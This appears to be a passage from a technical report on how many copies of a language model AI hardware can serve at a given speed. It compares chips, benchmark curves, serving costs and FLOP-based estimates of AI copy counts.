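
Amazon took this approach with Trainium3SR, which it announced on December 1, 2026. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) explains that the existing Trainium3 chip handles prefill and a new SRAM chip handles decode. Amazon demonstrated the system with Ergo, its new open model, which it says produces more than 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the SRAM chip added. The system is in limited preview. Neither Dotson's report nor the more detailed *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* by Dolejš gives the number of chips or the context length behind the 2,200 figure, so we can't tell how many copies Amazon gave up to reach that speed.

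Ergo is a large model to run from SRAM. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that it has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them per token. At half a byte per weight, it would fill 1,100 chips that each had as much SRAM as Groq's, before storing any cache. Three of every four of its attention layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, so the cache for those layers stops growing once the window is full. For a very long text, the total cache is little more than a quarter of the size it would be if every layer attended to the whole text. This saving matters because Ergo's context window extends to a million tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026).

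The baseline of 400 tokens per second is already fast. At that speed, if each pass yields one token, a Trainium3 server can read at most 1.8 TB per pass, less than a tenth of its memory. With its memory full, the server would run each copy at no more than 34 tokens per second without drafting. Trainium3SR therefore extends the fast end of the trade-off, where Amazon was already serving far fewer copies than the server's memory could hold.

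Moving the cache between chips also takes time. At 2,200 tokens per second, the median answer of 444 tokens in the AgentX benchmark would take 0.2 seconds. Sending a 5 GB cache over a 64 GB/s connection would add 0.08 seconds. An agent that had to clear the scarce SRAM during every tool call would have this delay each time it resumed. A faster connection, or a cache as compact as Ergo's, would reduce it.

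An operator can also split each layer between the two kinds of chip instead of moving the whole decode stage. The chips with HBM keep the caches and compute attention, while the SRAM chips hold the other weights, mainly the experts. Each token then crosses between the two groups in every layer. NVIDIA made the LPX rack compatible with its Vera Rubin systems, so an operator could combine them in this way. Each GPU in those systems has 576 times the memory of a Groq chip.

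The earlier figures for Kimi K2.6 give a rough idea of the benefit. On a GB200 rack with 100 agents, reading the weights and reading the caches each took about 0.9 milliseconds per step, and exchanges between chips added 0.6. If SRAM chips held the weights, and if sending data between them and the GPUs took no longer than the exchanges it replaced, each agent would speed up from about 425 to 670 tokens per second. With 2,600 agents, nearly all the reading is of caches, so each agent would gain only about 4 percent. Moving the weights would also free enough HBM for about 100 more agents. The split avoids the worst of the capacity problem, but nearly all of its benefit goes to operators who run few copies.

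A smaller KV cache would help operators who run many copies. Dolejš reports that Trainium4, which Amazon plans to launch in 2027, supports a new way of rounding numbers that made the cache 3.5 times smaller in Amazon's internal tests without reducing the model's quality. Like other ways of shrinking the cache, this would let operators run more long-running agents at the same speed, or the same number faster.

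### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is designed only for running models, not for training them. OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom and presented test results in August 2026. The tests, described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*, used SemiAnalysis' public InferenceX benchmark and three open models: GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. By OpenAI's figures, Jalapeño produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per kilowatt as NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks and finished requests 1.7 to 3.6 times faster.

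The comparison uses each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. Jalapeño produces 1.5 to 1.9 times as much per kilowatt, so one Jalapeño produces only 75 to 95 percent as much as one GB300. A company with a fixed supply of electricity could run more copies at the same speed, or the same number of copies faster. A company with a fixed number of chips would see little benefit except at high speeds.

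At the highest speeds the GB300 had previously reached (the shortest times between tokens), OpenAI claims 8.6 to 104.3 times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt. Ratios like these are easiest to reach where the GB300 can serve only a few copies, so they reflect the sharp drop in its output at its limit more than normal operation.

Part of Jalapeño's lead also depends on software, since its best efficiency advantage shrank to about 1.5 times when the GB300 used multi-token prediction. OpenAI did not test its chip against Vera Rubin, the newer NVIDIA system it had agreed to deploy from the second half of 2026.

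## How many copies must be given up to make each one faster?

An operator with a fixed set of chips can change the batch size, the number of chips that share one set of weights, and the number of chips set aside for prefill. For any required serial speed, some combination of these settings serves the most copies. The copies-speed frontier is this maximum plotted against speed. An operator below the frontier could run more copies at the same speed, or the same number of copies faster, without buying more hardware.

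Benchmarks usually plot throughput against speed instead. Dividing throughput by speed gives the number of copies, provided the throughput counts only generated tokens. If an operator doubles the speed of each copy and throughput stays the same, the number of copies halves. If throughput also halves, only a quarter of the copies remain. The share of throughput lost per doubling of speed is therefore a convenient exchange rate. For two points with speeds s₁ and s₂ and throughputs T₁ and T₂,

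share lost per doubling = 1 − (T₂/T₁)^(1/log₂(s₂/s₁))

### Why the curve steepens

For a rack of long-running agents, the time per token has three parts: reading the weights, a fixed delay t₀ for exchanges between chips, and reading the caches of all b copies. With W, K and B as before,

time per token = W/B + t₀ + bK/B

A copy that must run at speed s has 1/s seconds per token. Setting the two times equal, solving for b and multiplying by s gives the frontier:

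throughput = (B/K) × (1 − s/s_max), where s_max = 1/(W/B + t₀)

B/K is the throughput ceiling from the earlier memory calculation, and s_max is the speed each copy would approach if reading its cache took no time. Throughput falls linearly from the ceiling to zero as speed rises to s_max. For Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack, with 142,000 tokens of context per agent and 0.6 milliseconds of exchanges per step, the ceiling is 116,000 tokens per second and s_max is about 670 tokens per second.

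| Speed of each agent (tokens/s) | Agents | Throughput (tokens/s) | Throughput lost in the last doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 2,600 | 109,000 | |
| 84 | 1,200 | 101,000 | 7% |
| 168 | 520 | 87,000 | 14% |
| 336 | 170 | 58,000 | 33% |

When copies run slowly, speeding them up lowers total throughput only slightly. The rack spends nearly all its time reading their caches, so running fewer copies speeds up each one almost in proportion. In the middle of the range, throughput falls by roughly the same factor as speed rises. Doubling the speed from one third of s_max to two thirds, for example, halves the throughput. Close to the limit, going from 80 to 90 percent of s_max makes each copy only an eighth faster, but it halves the throughput and removes more than half of the copies.

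The formula assumes that every step reads all the weights. Below about a hundred copies, a sparse model reads fewer of its experts, so its real frontier can extend somewhat past s_max. With short texts on a single chip, the curve has an almost square corner. The H100 in the earlier example could run 300 copies at 47 tokens per second, but could not run a single copy faster than 48.

Operators also have to reorganize the machine as they move along the curve. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that the best way to divide DeepSeek R1 among eight B200 chips depended on the batch size. With 1 to 16 copies, it was best to split every expert across all eight chips, because some chips would otherwise have had no expert to run. From about 32 copies, it was better to put whole experts on separate chips. From 128 copies, it also helped to give every chip its own full set of attention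 weights and its own share of the requests. On larger systems, slow, high-volume service used up to four groups of chips for prefill for every decode group, while fast service used three or four decode groups for every prefill group.

### Erdil's full model

The earlier formula for the best number of chips assumed that an exchange takes the same time regardless of how much data the chips send. Under that assumption, when a large model runs on the number of chips that makes it fastest, exchanges take about two thirds of each step and reading takes one third, and the chips can still serve a batch of the critical size. Erdil calculates that the fastest service would then cost only about three times as much per token as the cheapest.

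Larger batches slow the exchanges between chips, because the chips have to send separate numbers for each copy. On eight H100s, a hundred copies add 16 microseconds to each exchange. With four exchanges in each of 80 layers, that adds 5 milliseconds per token, about as long as the chips need to read the 16-bit weights of Llama 3 70B. A batch of the critical size, nearly 300 copies, would add 15 milliseconds. An operator who wants fast service therefore has to run fewer copies than that and leave some of the arithmetic capacity idle.

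Erdil's full model accounts for this. Its inputs are the language model's design, the context length, and the chip's arithmetic speed, memory, and links to other chips. On H100s, those links carry 450 gigabytes per second within a server and 50 between servers. For each speed, it searches for the number of chips, the batch size, and the way of dividing the work that give the lowest cost. For Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights and no drafting, one efficient set-up runs 109 copies on seven chips at 99 tokens per second. On Erdil's assumptions, the critical batch size is about 280.

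The next table shows results with drafting, at an 80 percent acceptance rate and a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The first cost column is a lower bound because it counts only the arithmetic, with chips running at 70 percent of their peak arithmetic speed. The costs at top speed are calculated from the number of chips and the rent.

| Model (8-bit weights) | Arithmetic alone, per million tokens | Efficient set-up | Cost per million tokens | Top speed, one copy | Cost per million tokens |
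| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $0.03 | 247 copies on 54 chips, 116 tokens/s | $1.10 | 215 tokens/s on 14 chips | $36 |
| Llama 3 70B | $0.06 | 136 copies on 7 chips, 107 tokens/s | $0.27 | 189 tokens/s on 24 chips | $71 |

Running DeepSeek-V3 at top speed costs 33 times as much as running it in the efficient set-up, but is less than twice as fast. For Llama 3 70B, top speed costs about 260 times as much. These figures are extremes. They apply to an operator who ignores cost and runs only one copy. Adding a few more copies of a dense model would hardly slow the first, so a speed just below the maximum would be far cheaper.

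To pick the efficient set-ups, Erdil assumed that a token's value to customers is proportional to the speed of the service raised to some power, and looked for the most value per dollar. A power of about 3 matched the speeds that providers offered, but the figures in the table use 4. Because each chosen set-up has the highest possible value of speed⁴ ÷ cost, any set-up that is x times faster must cost at least x⁴ times as much per token. The frontier is therefore steep above these points, and making the service 20 percent faster would at least double the cost per token.

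The model fits the providers' speeds only if they used drafting or something like it. In Erdil's 2024 data, the leading provider on NVIDIA chips ran Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents per million tokens. Without drafting, the model's limit for 8-bit weights is 152 tokens per second at any price, and below 150 at 90 cents. Adding drafting to the model makes the provider's speed possible at that price, though Erdil notes that faster exchange software could also explain it. Erdil chose the value of speed to match the same data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

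Long contexts raise the cost of slow service most. A copy of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights, has a 36-gigabyte cache at 100,000 tokens of context. Reading that cache on H100s costs about $6 per million output tokens at any batch size. Large batches can no longer bring the price down to a few cents, so the price gap between slow and fast service narrows. Erdil expects slow service with DeepSeek-V3 to cost about a sixth as much at this length, because its cache is much smaller.

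### Counting agents at a required speed

The most direct way to find a point on the frontier is to fix a speed and add copies until the machine can no longer sustain that speed. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a benchmark that did this with recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns and a mean input of about 27,000 tokens. The software doubled the number of agents until the machine missed a target, then searched for the exact limit. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the target speeds were 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second. Three quarters of requests had to reach the target speed, and 95 percent had to receive their first token within 10, 5 or 3 seconds.

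At the slowest target, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip and 1.4 per H200. A full rack of 72 GB300s would serve about 4,100 agents at that rate. NVIDIA lists the slowest target as 30 tokens per second, not 20, so the exact speed is uncertain. In the AgentX results described earlier, the same model on the same type of chip served 21 sessions per chip at more than 50 tokens per second. Those agents were about twice as fast, but their contexts were also several times longer, so the comparison does not show how much of the drop from 57.5 to 21 is due to speed.

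Artificial Analysis has since changed its main result. Its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a curve of total throughput against speed, measured at fixed numbers of agents. The throughput now includes input tokens, even cached ones.

### Curves from AgentX and InferenceX

AgentX's throughput also consists mostly of input tokens, so dividing it by speed does not give the number of copies. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* explains that the benchmark's "concurrency" counts live agent sessions, some of which are waiting for a tool while others have several subagents generating at once.

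SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B — GB200 NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72* (2026) gives the number of agents and their speed for a model with 744 billion weights. The values are interpolations between benchmark runs.

| Speed (tokens/s) | Agents, GB200 | Tokens/s per chip, GB200 | Agents, GB300 | Tokens/s per chip, GB300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 135 | 76 | 14,234 | 48 | 16,586 |
| 187 | 46 | 9,530 | 45 | 8,232 |
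| 240 | 5 | 5,081 | 9 | 4,925 |

On the GB200, when each agent's speed rose 78 percent, from 135 to 240 tokens per second, the number of agents fell 93 percent, from 76 to 5, but throughput per chip fell only 64 percent. If both set-ups had used the same number of chips, each fast agent would have had to process more than five times as many tokens per second as each slow one. That is implausible for agents that generate less than twice as fast, so the fast set-up probably used fewer chips. On the GB300, between 135 and 187 tokens per second, throughput per chip halved while the number of agents hardly changed, so the faster set-up probably used at least twice as many chips.

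Throughput per chip is therefore the better guide to how many copies must be given up for speed. On the GB200, the number of agents per chip probably fell by 64 to 80 percent. The drop is 64 percent if a faster agent processes no more tokens per second than a slow one, and 80 percent if its token use rises in proportion to its speed. For agents that pause to use tools, the drop is somewhere in between.

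The GB200 throughputs lie almost exactly on a straight line, as the memory formula predicts. Extending the line gives a top speed of about 300 tokens per second, close to the 291 at which SemiAnalysis's comparison ends. Interpolation may account for part of this fit, and the GB300 curve is not straight.

DeepSeek V4 Pro loses more throughput as each copy gets faster. On GB200 chips, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 NVL72* lists 65,387 tokens per second per chip at a speed of 100, 18,646 at 150 and 3,017 at 200. Doubling the speed from 100 to 200 therefore reduced throughput by 95 percent. The listed throughput at a speed of 75 is 55,496, but the true maximum must be at least 65,387, because the set-up that achieves 100 also meets a requirement of 75. The tests found no slower set-up that produced more than that. Throughput may level off at low speeds, or engineers may not have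 tuned the slower set-ups as well.

InferenceX's older tests use requests of fixed length and cover a wider range. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes one set-up in which raising the speed of each copy from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per chip. Each copy ran about ten times faster, but each chip's total output fell about thirtyfold, so each chip served roughly 300 times fewer copies.

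Better software can make the fastest copies faster. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, a program that compiles the whole decode pass into a single operation that stays on the chip. With 8,000 tokens of input, TileRT ran one copy of a GLM-5 model on eight B200s at 340 tokens per second. The fastest conventional set-up, on GB300s, reached 181. Another conventional GB300 set-up ran 12 copies at 154 tokens per second. Counting input, it produced about 240 tokens per second per chip, compared with 160 for TileRT. TileRT was therefore more than twice as fast as the 12-copy set-up, with only a third less throughput per chip. But TileRT could serve only one request at a time on each server, and it supported very few models.

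Even this is far below the limit set by memory bandwidth. Eight B200s have enough bandwidth to run a single copy of GLM-5 with 4-bit weights at about 3,000 tokens per second. TileRT reached less than a quarter of that speed. It used 8-bit weights, which would halve the limit, but that explains only part of the gap.

### The cost of answering promptly

A copy can generate text quickly but still be slow to start. Quilici and colleagues found that some AgentX set-ups combined high throughput with good generation speed by making agents wait much longer for their first token. One AMD set-up held back new requests for up to 30 decode passes to process them in fuller batches.

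*Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured what a system gives up by responding quickly when no person is waiting. The researchers ran Qwen-2.5-32B on eight H20s, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. They replayed 1,000 agent sessions of ten rounds each, with each session sending its next request as soon as the previous one finished. They varied how quickly the system responded by changing the size of the pieces in which it processed new inputs. Smaller pieces let the system switch between requests more often, so the researchers used small pieces to represent a strict limit on the wait for a first token.

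| Context per request | No limit (tokens/s) | Tightest setting (tokens/s) | Throughput lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 6,400 | 5,440 | 15% |
| 32,000 | 5,820 | 3,490 | 40% |
| 64,000 | 5,130 | 2,050 | 60% |

The loss grows with context because the system must reread the weights for every piece of the input. At the tightest setting, with pieces of 512 tokens, an input of 64,000 tokens takes about 128 passes. With no limit, throughput kept rising up to 128 sessions, compared with about 64 at the tightest setting.

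These losses mainly reflect the wait for the first token, so they don't belong on a curve of speed against throughput. Piece size is also an imperfect measure of that wait, because small pieces are just as useful for keeping other copies from pausing. Most operators would see a smaller effect. With pieces of 8,192 tokens, a typical production setting, throughput at the longest context was 4,260 tokens per second, 17 percent lower than without the limit. The paper's figure of 20 percent is the gain from removing the limit. For simulated human users, who paused between requests, the difference was only about 2 percent.

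The researchers' system, which removed the limits, produced only 5.3 percent more than standard software. Their workload also had little prefix reuse. A coding agent that finds more than 95 percent of its input in the cache has much less to process before its first token, so it would lose less. Lian and colleagues acknowledge this and leave measuring the effect to future work.

### Prices for fast and slow service

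In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that ran the same model at about 2.5 times the speed. Patel and colleagues put its price at 6 to 12 times the standard price, while mlechner's blog post from the same month, *The Economics of LLM Inference*, puts it at three times.

The higher range is close to what one would expect from hardware costs. Patel and colleagues estimate that running DeepSeek R1 on B200 chips cost $0.56 per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second and about $4 at 125, seven times as much for the same 2.5-fold gain in speed. This suggests that Anthropic did not need special chips to offer fast mode, but Opus and DeepSeek R1 are different models, and Anthropic does not publish its costs.

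Competition can cause prices to diverge from costs. In the same article, one provider sold DeepSeek R1 at 36 tokens per second for $5.40 per million output tokens, while another sold it at 167 tokens per second for $6. The second provider was 4.6 times as fast but charged 11 percent more for output and 48 percent more for input. Comparing these prices would understate the cost of speed. The fast provider reduced its costs by using 4-bit weights, while Patel and colleagues estimate that the slow one's cost was at most $2.96 per million output tokens, a margin of at least 45 percent.

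Prices also depend on how busy the hardware is. OpenAI and Google sell a discounted service that returns answers within 24 hours. Pope's curves showed that larger batches save little beyond a certain size, but mlechner explains that a discount can also help providers fill the quiet hours on chips they need for their busiest ones. A provider that is short of chips can charge more for fast service than the extra hardware costs, because each fast customer takes capacity from many slow ones. A price ratio therefore reflects the provider's margin and the scarcity of its chips as well as the shape of the frontier.

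### Exchange rates compared

The table converts these results into losses per doubling of speed. Where the speeds differ by less than a factor of two, it extrapolates to a full doubling, which the hardware may not be able to reach. The last column assumes that a copy's token use rises in proportion to its speed. Agents that often wait for tools would lose somewhat fewer copies.

| Source | Model and hardware | Speeds (tokens/s) | Throughput lost per doubling | Copies lost per doubling |
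| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory formula | Kimi K2.6, GB200 | 42 to 84 | 7% | 53% |
| Memory formula | Kimi K2.6, GB200 | 168 to 336 | 33% | 67% |
| Erdil, full model | Llama 3 70B, H100 | above 107 | at least 94% | at least 97% |
| SemiAnalysis, InferenceX | One set-up, fixed-length requests | 25 to 260 | 63% | 82% |
| Patel and colleagues, costs | DeepSeek R1, B200 | 50 to 125 | 77% | 89% |
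| SemiAnalysis, AgentX | GLM 5.3, GB200 | 135 to 187 | 57% | 79% |
| SemiAnalysis, AgentX | GLM 5.3, GB200 | 187 to 240 | 83% | 91% |
| SemiAnalysis, AgentX | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB200 | 100 to 200 | 95% | 98% |
| Fast-mode prices | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 times standard | 56–85% | 78–92% |

Much of the disagreement arises because the speed ranges cover different parts of their curves. For Kimi K2.6, 84 tokens per second is an eighth of the formula's maximum. Erdil's 107 tokens per second is more than half of the maximum for Llama 3 70B on H100s, and 200 is close to the fastest that DeepSeek V4 Pro ran on GB200s. In the two GLM 5.3 rows, which come from the same curve, the loss rises from 57 to 83 percent as the speed approaches the limit.

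The formula also leaves out startup delays within a chip, prefill, and the extra exchange time for larger batches, all of which affect measured systems. Its limit of 670 tokens per second is more than twice the highest speed in the GLM 5.3 comparison, so a real system reaches the steep part of the curve at a much lower speed. The first row is probably too optimistic for speeds above about 100 tokens per second, and none of the measurements shows such a small loss over a full doubling of speed.

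Drafting can change the result as much as the choice of chip. Patel and colleagues found that multi-token prediction cut the cost of running DeepSeek R1 at 150 tokens per second on GB300s from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. It made room to run many copies at that speed, which was otherwise close to the limit. A curve can also look steep because nobody has tuned the software for fast service. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes the poor results of NVIDIA's older Hopper chips on that model largely to missing software.

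On newer hardware, the steep part of the trade-off comes at higher speeds. At 160 tokens per second, where GB300 is near its limit, NVIDIA measured up to 30 times as much throughput per megawatt on Vera Rubin for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the February tests, GB200 racks produced about 10 times as many tokens per dollar as H100s at 40 tokens per second, and 65 times as many at 116.

Connecting more chips helps mostly when each copy runs slowly. At 60 tokens per second per copy, a chip in a GB200 rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200 in an eight-chip server, but at 130 it had almost no advantage. At the higher speed, so few copies were running that the work fitted on eight chips, and the fast links to the other 64 no longer helped.

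## Why does peak FLOP/s overstate how many copies can be served?

Estimates of how many AI copies a stock of chips could run often rest on one property of the hardware, its peak FLOP/s. Let C be that peak, N the number of weights the model uses per token, and s the serial speed of each copy. Each token takes 2N operations, so

number of copies = C ÷ (2N × s)

The GB200 rack from the earlier examples has a peak of 720 PFLOP/s for 4-bit numbers, where one PFLOP/s is a million billion operations per second. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion weights and needs 64 billion operations per token, so at peak the rack should produce about 11 million tokens per second. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable. At that speed, the rack would serve about 320,000 copies.

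Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* counted copies in a similar way. He estimated that the developer of the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He wanted to show that AIs no more capable than people could still defeat humanity because there would be so many of them. The estimate compares the operations needed for training with those needed to run a copy, and leaves out memory. It is based on the operations chips actually perform in training, so it already allows for some idle time, but chips are idle far more in decode than in training.

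Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the same rack running the same model would actually produce about 400,000 output tokens per second, for requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. That is enough for about 11,400 copies at 35 tokens per second each, or one twenty-eighth of the simple count.

### Where the factor of 28 comes from

At peak speed, the rack takes 0.09 milliseconds to multiply the 1,000 output tokens of one request by the model's weights. The simple count includes only this time.

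The largest omission is the input. The rack must run 8,000 input tokens through the same weights before it can produce the answer's first token, so it processes nine tokens for every one it delivers, and the time rises to 0.8 milliseconds.

Attention adds about as much again. Epoch AI assumes that the chips do this part with 8-bit numbers, at half the speed of 4-bit ones. The estimate for all the arithmetic is 1 millisecond in prefill and 0.5 in decode. (Elsewhere the same article gives 0.3 for decode, which would make the total 1.3 instead of 1.5.)

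The rack also has to read its memory. Reading the 500 GB of weights once per step takes 869 milliseconds over 1,000 steps, however many copies share it, and reading the caches adds 0.5 milliseconds per copy. With chunked prefill, reading and arithmetic overlap, so the slower of the two sets the pace. For b copies,

time to serve all b requests = max(1.5b, 869 + 0.5b) milliseconds

With 100 copies, reading takes 919 microseconds and arithmetic only 150, so the rack produces 109,000 tokens per second, about 1 percent of the simple count. The two times are equal at about 870 copies, where each copy runs at nearly 770 tokens per second. Adding more copies slows each one down and leaves total throughput at about 667,000 tokens per second. An operator may still want more copies, because if 35 tokens per second is fast enough for each, the rack can serve about twenty times as many with the same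 total output.

With 25,000 tokens of input, the crossover falls to about 130 copies. Solving the formula for the general case gives

crossover = 869 ÷ (arithmetic per request − cache reading per request)

with both times in milliseconds. The difference is 1 millisecond for the shorter input and must be about 6.7 for the longer one. It grows faster than the input because a longer text has more tokens and each of them has more earlier tokens to attend to.

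The chips cannot completely overlap reading from memory with arithmetic, because they have to run attention separately for each request. Epoch AI's more detailed calculation accounts for this. The article gives the result before adjustment for real-world losses as 610,000 tokens per second in one place and 640,000 in another.

| Work included | Rack time per request | Output tokens/s | Copies at 35 tokens/s |
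| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, output tokens only | 0.09 ms | 11,250,000 | 321,000 |
| Weights, input and output tokens | 0.8 ms | 1,250,000 | 36,000 |
| Attention arithmetic as well | 1.5 ms | 667,000 | 19,000 |
| Incomplete overlap | about 1.6 ms | 610,000–640,000 | 17,000–18,000 |
| Losses on real hardware | 2.5 ms | 400,000 | 11,400 |

Bandwidth has little effect on the figures in this table because the inputs are fairly short and the copies run slowly. At higher speeds, the rack serves fewer copies, so fewer share each read of the weights, and bandwidth becomes the main limit.

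### Fitting the model to benchmark runs

The last row depends on measurements from 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. Epoch AI took the runs from the InferenceX benchmark and used the theoretical model to predict each run's wait for the first token and time per token after that. On average, the theoretical model overestimated performance by a factor of five.

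The researchers then adjusted three numbers until the predictions matched the measurements as closely as possible. The best fit gave the figures quoted earlier: 65 percent of peak arithmetic speed, 30 percent of rated bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The three effects can be separated because they matter in different benchmark runs. Slower arithmetic lengthens prefill, lower bandwidth lengthens decode, and a fixed delay matters most when few copies are running.

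For the 8,000-token case, nearly all of the final loss comes from arithmetic, since 65 percent of 640,000 is already 416,000.

The crossover of 870 copies assumes rated speeds, and it is higher with the fitted values. Arithmetic takes 2.3 milliseconds per request. Per thousand steps, reading the weights takes 2,900 milliseconds instead of 869, fixed delays add 5,000, and reading each copy's cache adds 1.6. Without drafting, arithmetic takes as long as the reads and delays combined only above 10,000 copies. If drafting yields three tokens per pass, the crossover is roughly 1,500 copies, or somewhat fewer once the extra arithmetic for checking drafts is included. A real rack therefore has idle arithmetic capacity at batch sizes where it would have none if it ran at its rated speeds.

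Each of the three numbers in the fit is a single average over different chips and set-ups. The largest Kimi runs in the benchmark also used much less hardware than a full rack, so the estimate of 400,000 is an extrapolation, though the theoretical model's error was smaller in the runs with higher throughput.

### The world's GB200 and GB300 chips

By the end of 2025, NVIDIA had sold about 27,000 racks' worth of GB200 chips and 21,000 of GB300, according to Epoch AI. Together they made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, measured in FLOP/s. At 64 billion operations per token, their combined peak would produce about 660 billion tokens per second. That would be enough for 19 billion copies running at 35 tokens per second, or more than two per person alive.

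The next table compares this with Epoch AI's calibrated estimates, which all assume 1,000 tokens of output. The last three columns follow from the throughput.

| Input per request | Output tokens/s | Copies at 35 tokens/s | Copies per rack | Simple count is too high by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 11,900 | 33 times |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 3,600 | 110 times |
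| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 300 | 1,300 times |

Since the error depends so strongly on the length of the input, no fixed discount can correct a count based on FLOP/s.

The middle row's estimate of 50 copies per chip is close to the 57.5 agents per GB300 chip that NVIDIA reported in the AgentPerf benchmark, where inputs averaged 27,000 tokens. The agreement is partly luck, because the benchmark used a different model, allowed a slower speed and let the software reuse cached text.

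All three rows are for a fairly small model by the standards of leading companies. Epoch AI guesses from prices that GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was significantly larger than Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on the group's index of AI capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the strongest models are also larger, the same chips would run fewer copies of them.

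Actual traffic was well below the upper estimates. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, most of them probably input. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, about 130 million tokens per second were output, which fewer than 4 million copies could produce at 35 tokens per second each. Exponential View estimated that all providers together processed 5 billion tokens per second, which would take about 16 million copies under the same assumptions.

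### If the rack does not have to reread everything

The 128,000-token case is the one most like a long-running agent, but it is too pessimistic because Epoch AI treats every request as a single turn. The rack therefore processes all 128,000 tokens again for each 1,000 it produces, whereas more than 95 percent of a coding agent's input is already in the cache. This assumption matters a great deal because agentic work now dominates production traffic, as Quilici and colleagues report.

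At 500 million tokens per second over 48,000 racks, each request takes very roughly 96 milliseconds of rack time. Reading a 4.5 GB cache a thousand times at 30 percent of rated bandwidth would take 26 milliseconds, or 9 milliseconds if drafting yields three tokens per pass. Epoch AI assumes drafting, so about 87 of the 96 milliseconds remain, nearly all for prefill.

Suppose that 96 percent of the input is in the cache, so that only about 5,000 tokens are new. Their prefill would take about 7 milliseconds. That is more than 4 percent of the original prefill time because the new tokens come at the end of the text, where each attends to about twice as many tokens as the average one. With drafting, the whole request would then take about 16 milliseconds instead of 96, and the racks could serve six times as many copies. Without drafting, the gain over the published estimate would be about threefold.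 The median answer in AgentX is shorter, so there is more new input per output token, and the gain with drafting would be closer to fourfold.

Prefix reuse would therefore raise the long-context estimate from 14 million copies to roughly 40 to 90 million, or 900 to 1,800 per rack. In AgentX, each GB300 chip served 21 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro at a higher speed, which would come to 1,500 sessions on a full rack. The equivalent figure for the much larger Kimi K3 was only about 200.

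This also weakens Epoch AI's warning that existing chips would struggle to meet demand with 128,000-token inputs if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Apple and Meta reportedly do. Meeting that demand would take between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With prefix reuse, the chips could produce 1.5 to 3 billion, which covers most of that range. But demand was growing about tenfold a year by the article's imperfect measures, so the extra capacity would delay a shortage by less than a year.

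### Counting by the tightest limit

A better estimate does a separate division for each of the three limits and takes the smallest result. Let e be the share of peak FLOP/s that the chips achieve, and f the share of rated bandwidth. Let a be the number of operations per output token, including attention and the token's share of the work on uncached input, and let g be the number of tokens that each pass yields. M is the memory capacity. As before, W is the size of the weights, K is the size of one copy's cache, and B is the bandwidth.

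arithmetic limit = eC ÷ (a × s)

bandwidth limit = (g × f × B ÷ s − W) ÷ K

capacity limit = (M − W) ÷ K

The rough results below are for a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens per second, with 128,000 tokens of context and 96 percent of the input cached.

| Limit | Copies per rack |
| --- | --- |
| Peak FLOP/s, simple count | 320,000 |
| Arithmetic, with attention and new input, at 65% of peak | 2,600 |
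| Bandwidth at 30% of the rated figure, no drafting | 990 |
| Bandwidth at 30%, three tokens per pass | 3,200 |
| Memory capacity | 2,900 |

The last four figures are within about a factor of three of each other, so improving only one property of the rack would soon make another the limit. Arithmetic does matter, but the relevant quantity is what remains after attention and input, which the simple count overstates by more than a hundredfold. The true number of copies is lower than the smallest limit because the work overlaps imperfectly, each step has a fixed delay, and agents waiting for tools also take up memory.

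### Ranking chips by more than arithmetic

FLOP/s is as poor a guide to the differences between chips as it is to their absolute performance. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares hardware using Epoch AI's new Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Bogaart and colleagues explain that the group built the index because inference performance can improve much more than FLOP/s suggests.

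The H100 and H200 have the same peak FLOP/s, but the H200 can serve many more copies because it has more memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth for the H200, against 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s for the H100. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model with 4,000 tokens of context per copy, the H100 had room for seven copies, while the H200 would have room for 54. Each copy would run more slowly on the H200, at 34 tokens per second instead of 42, but the chip's total output would be about six times as high.

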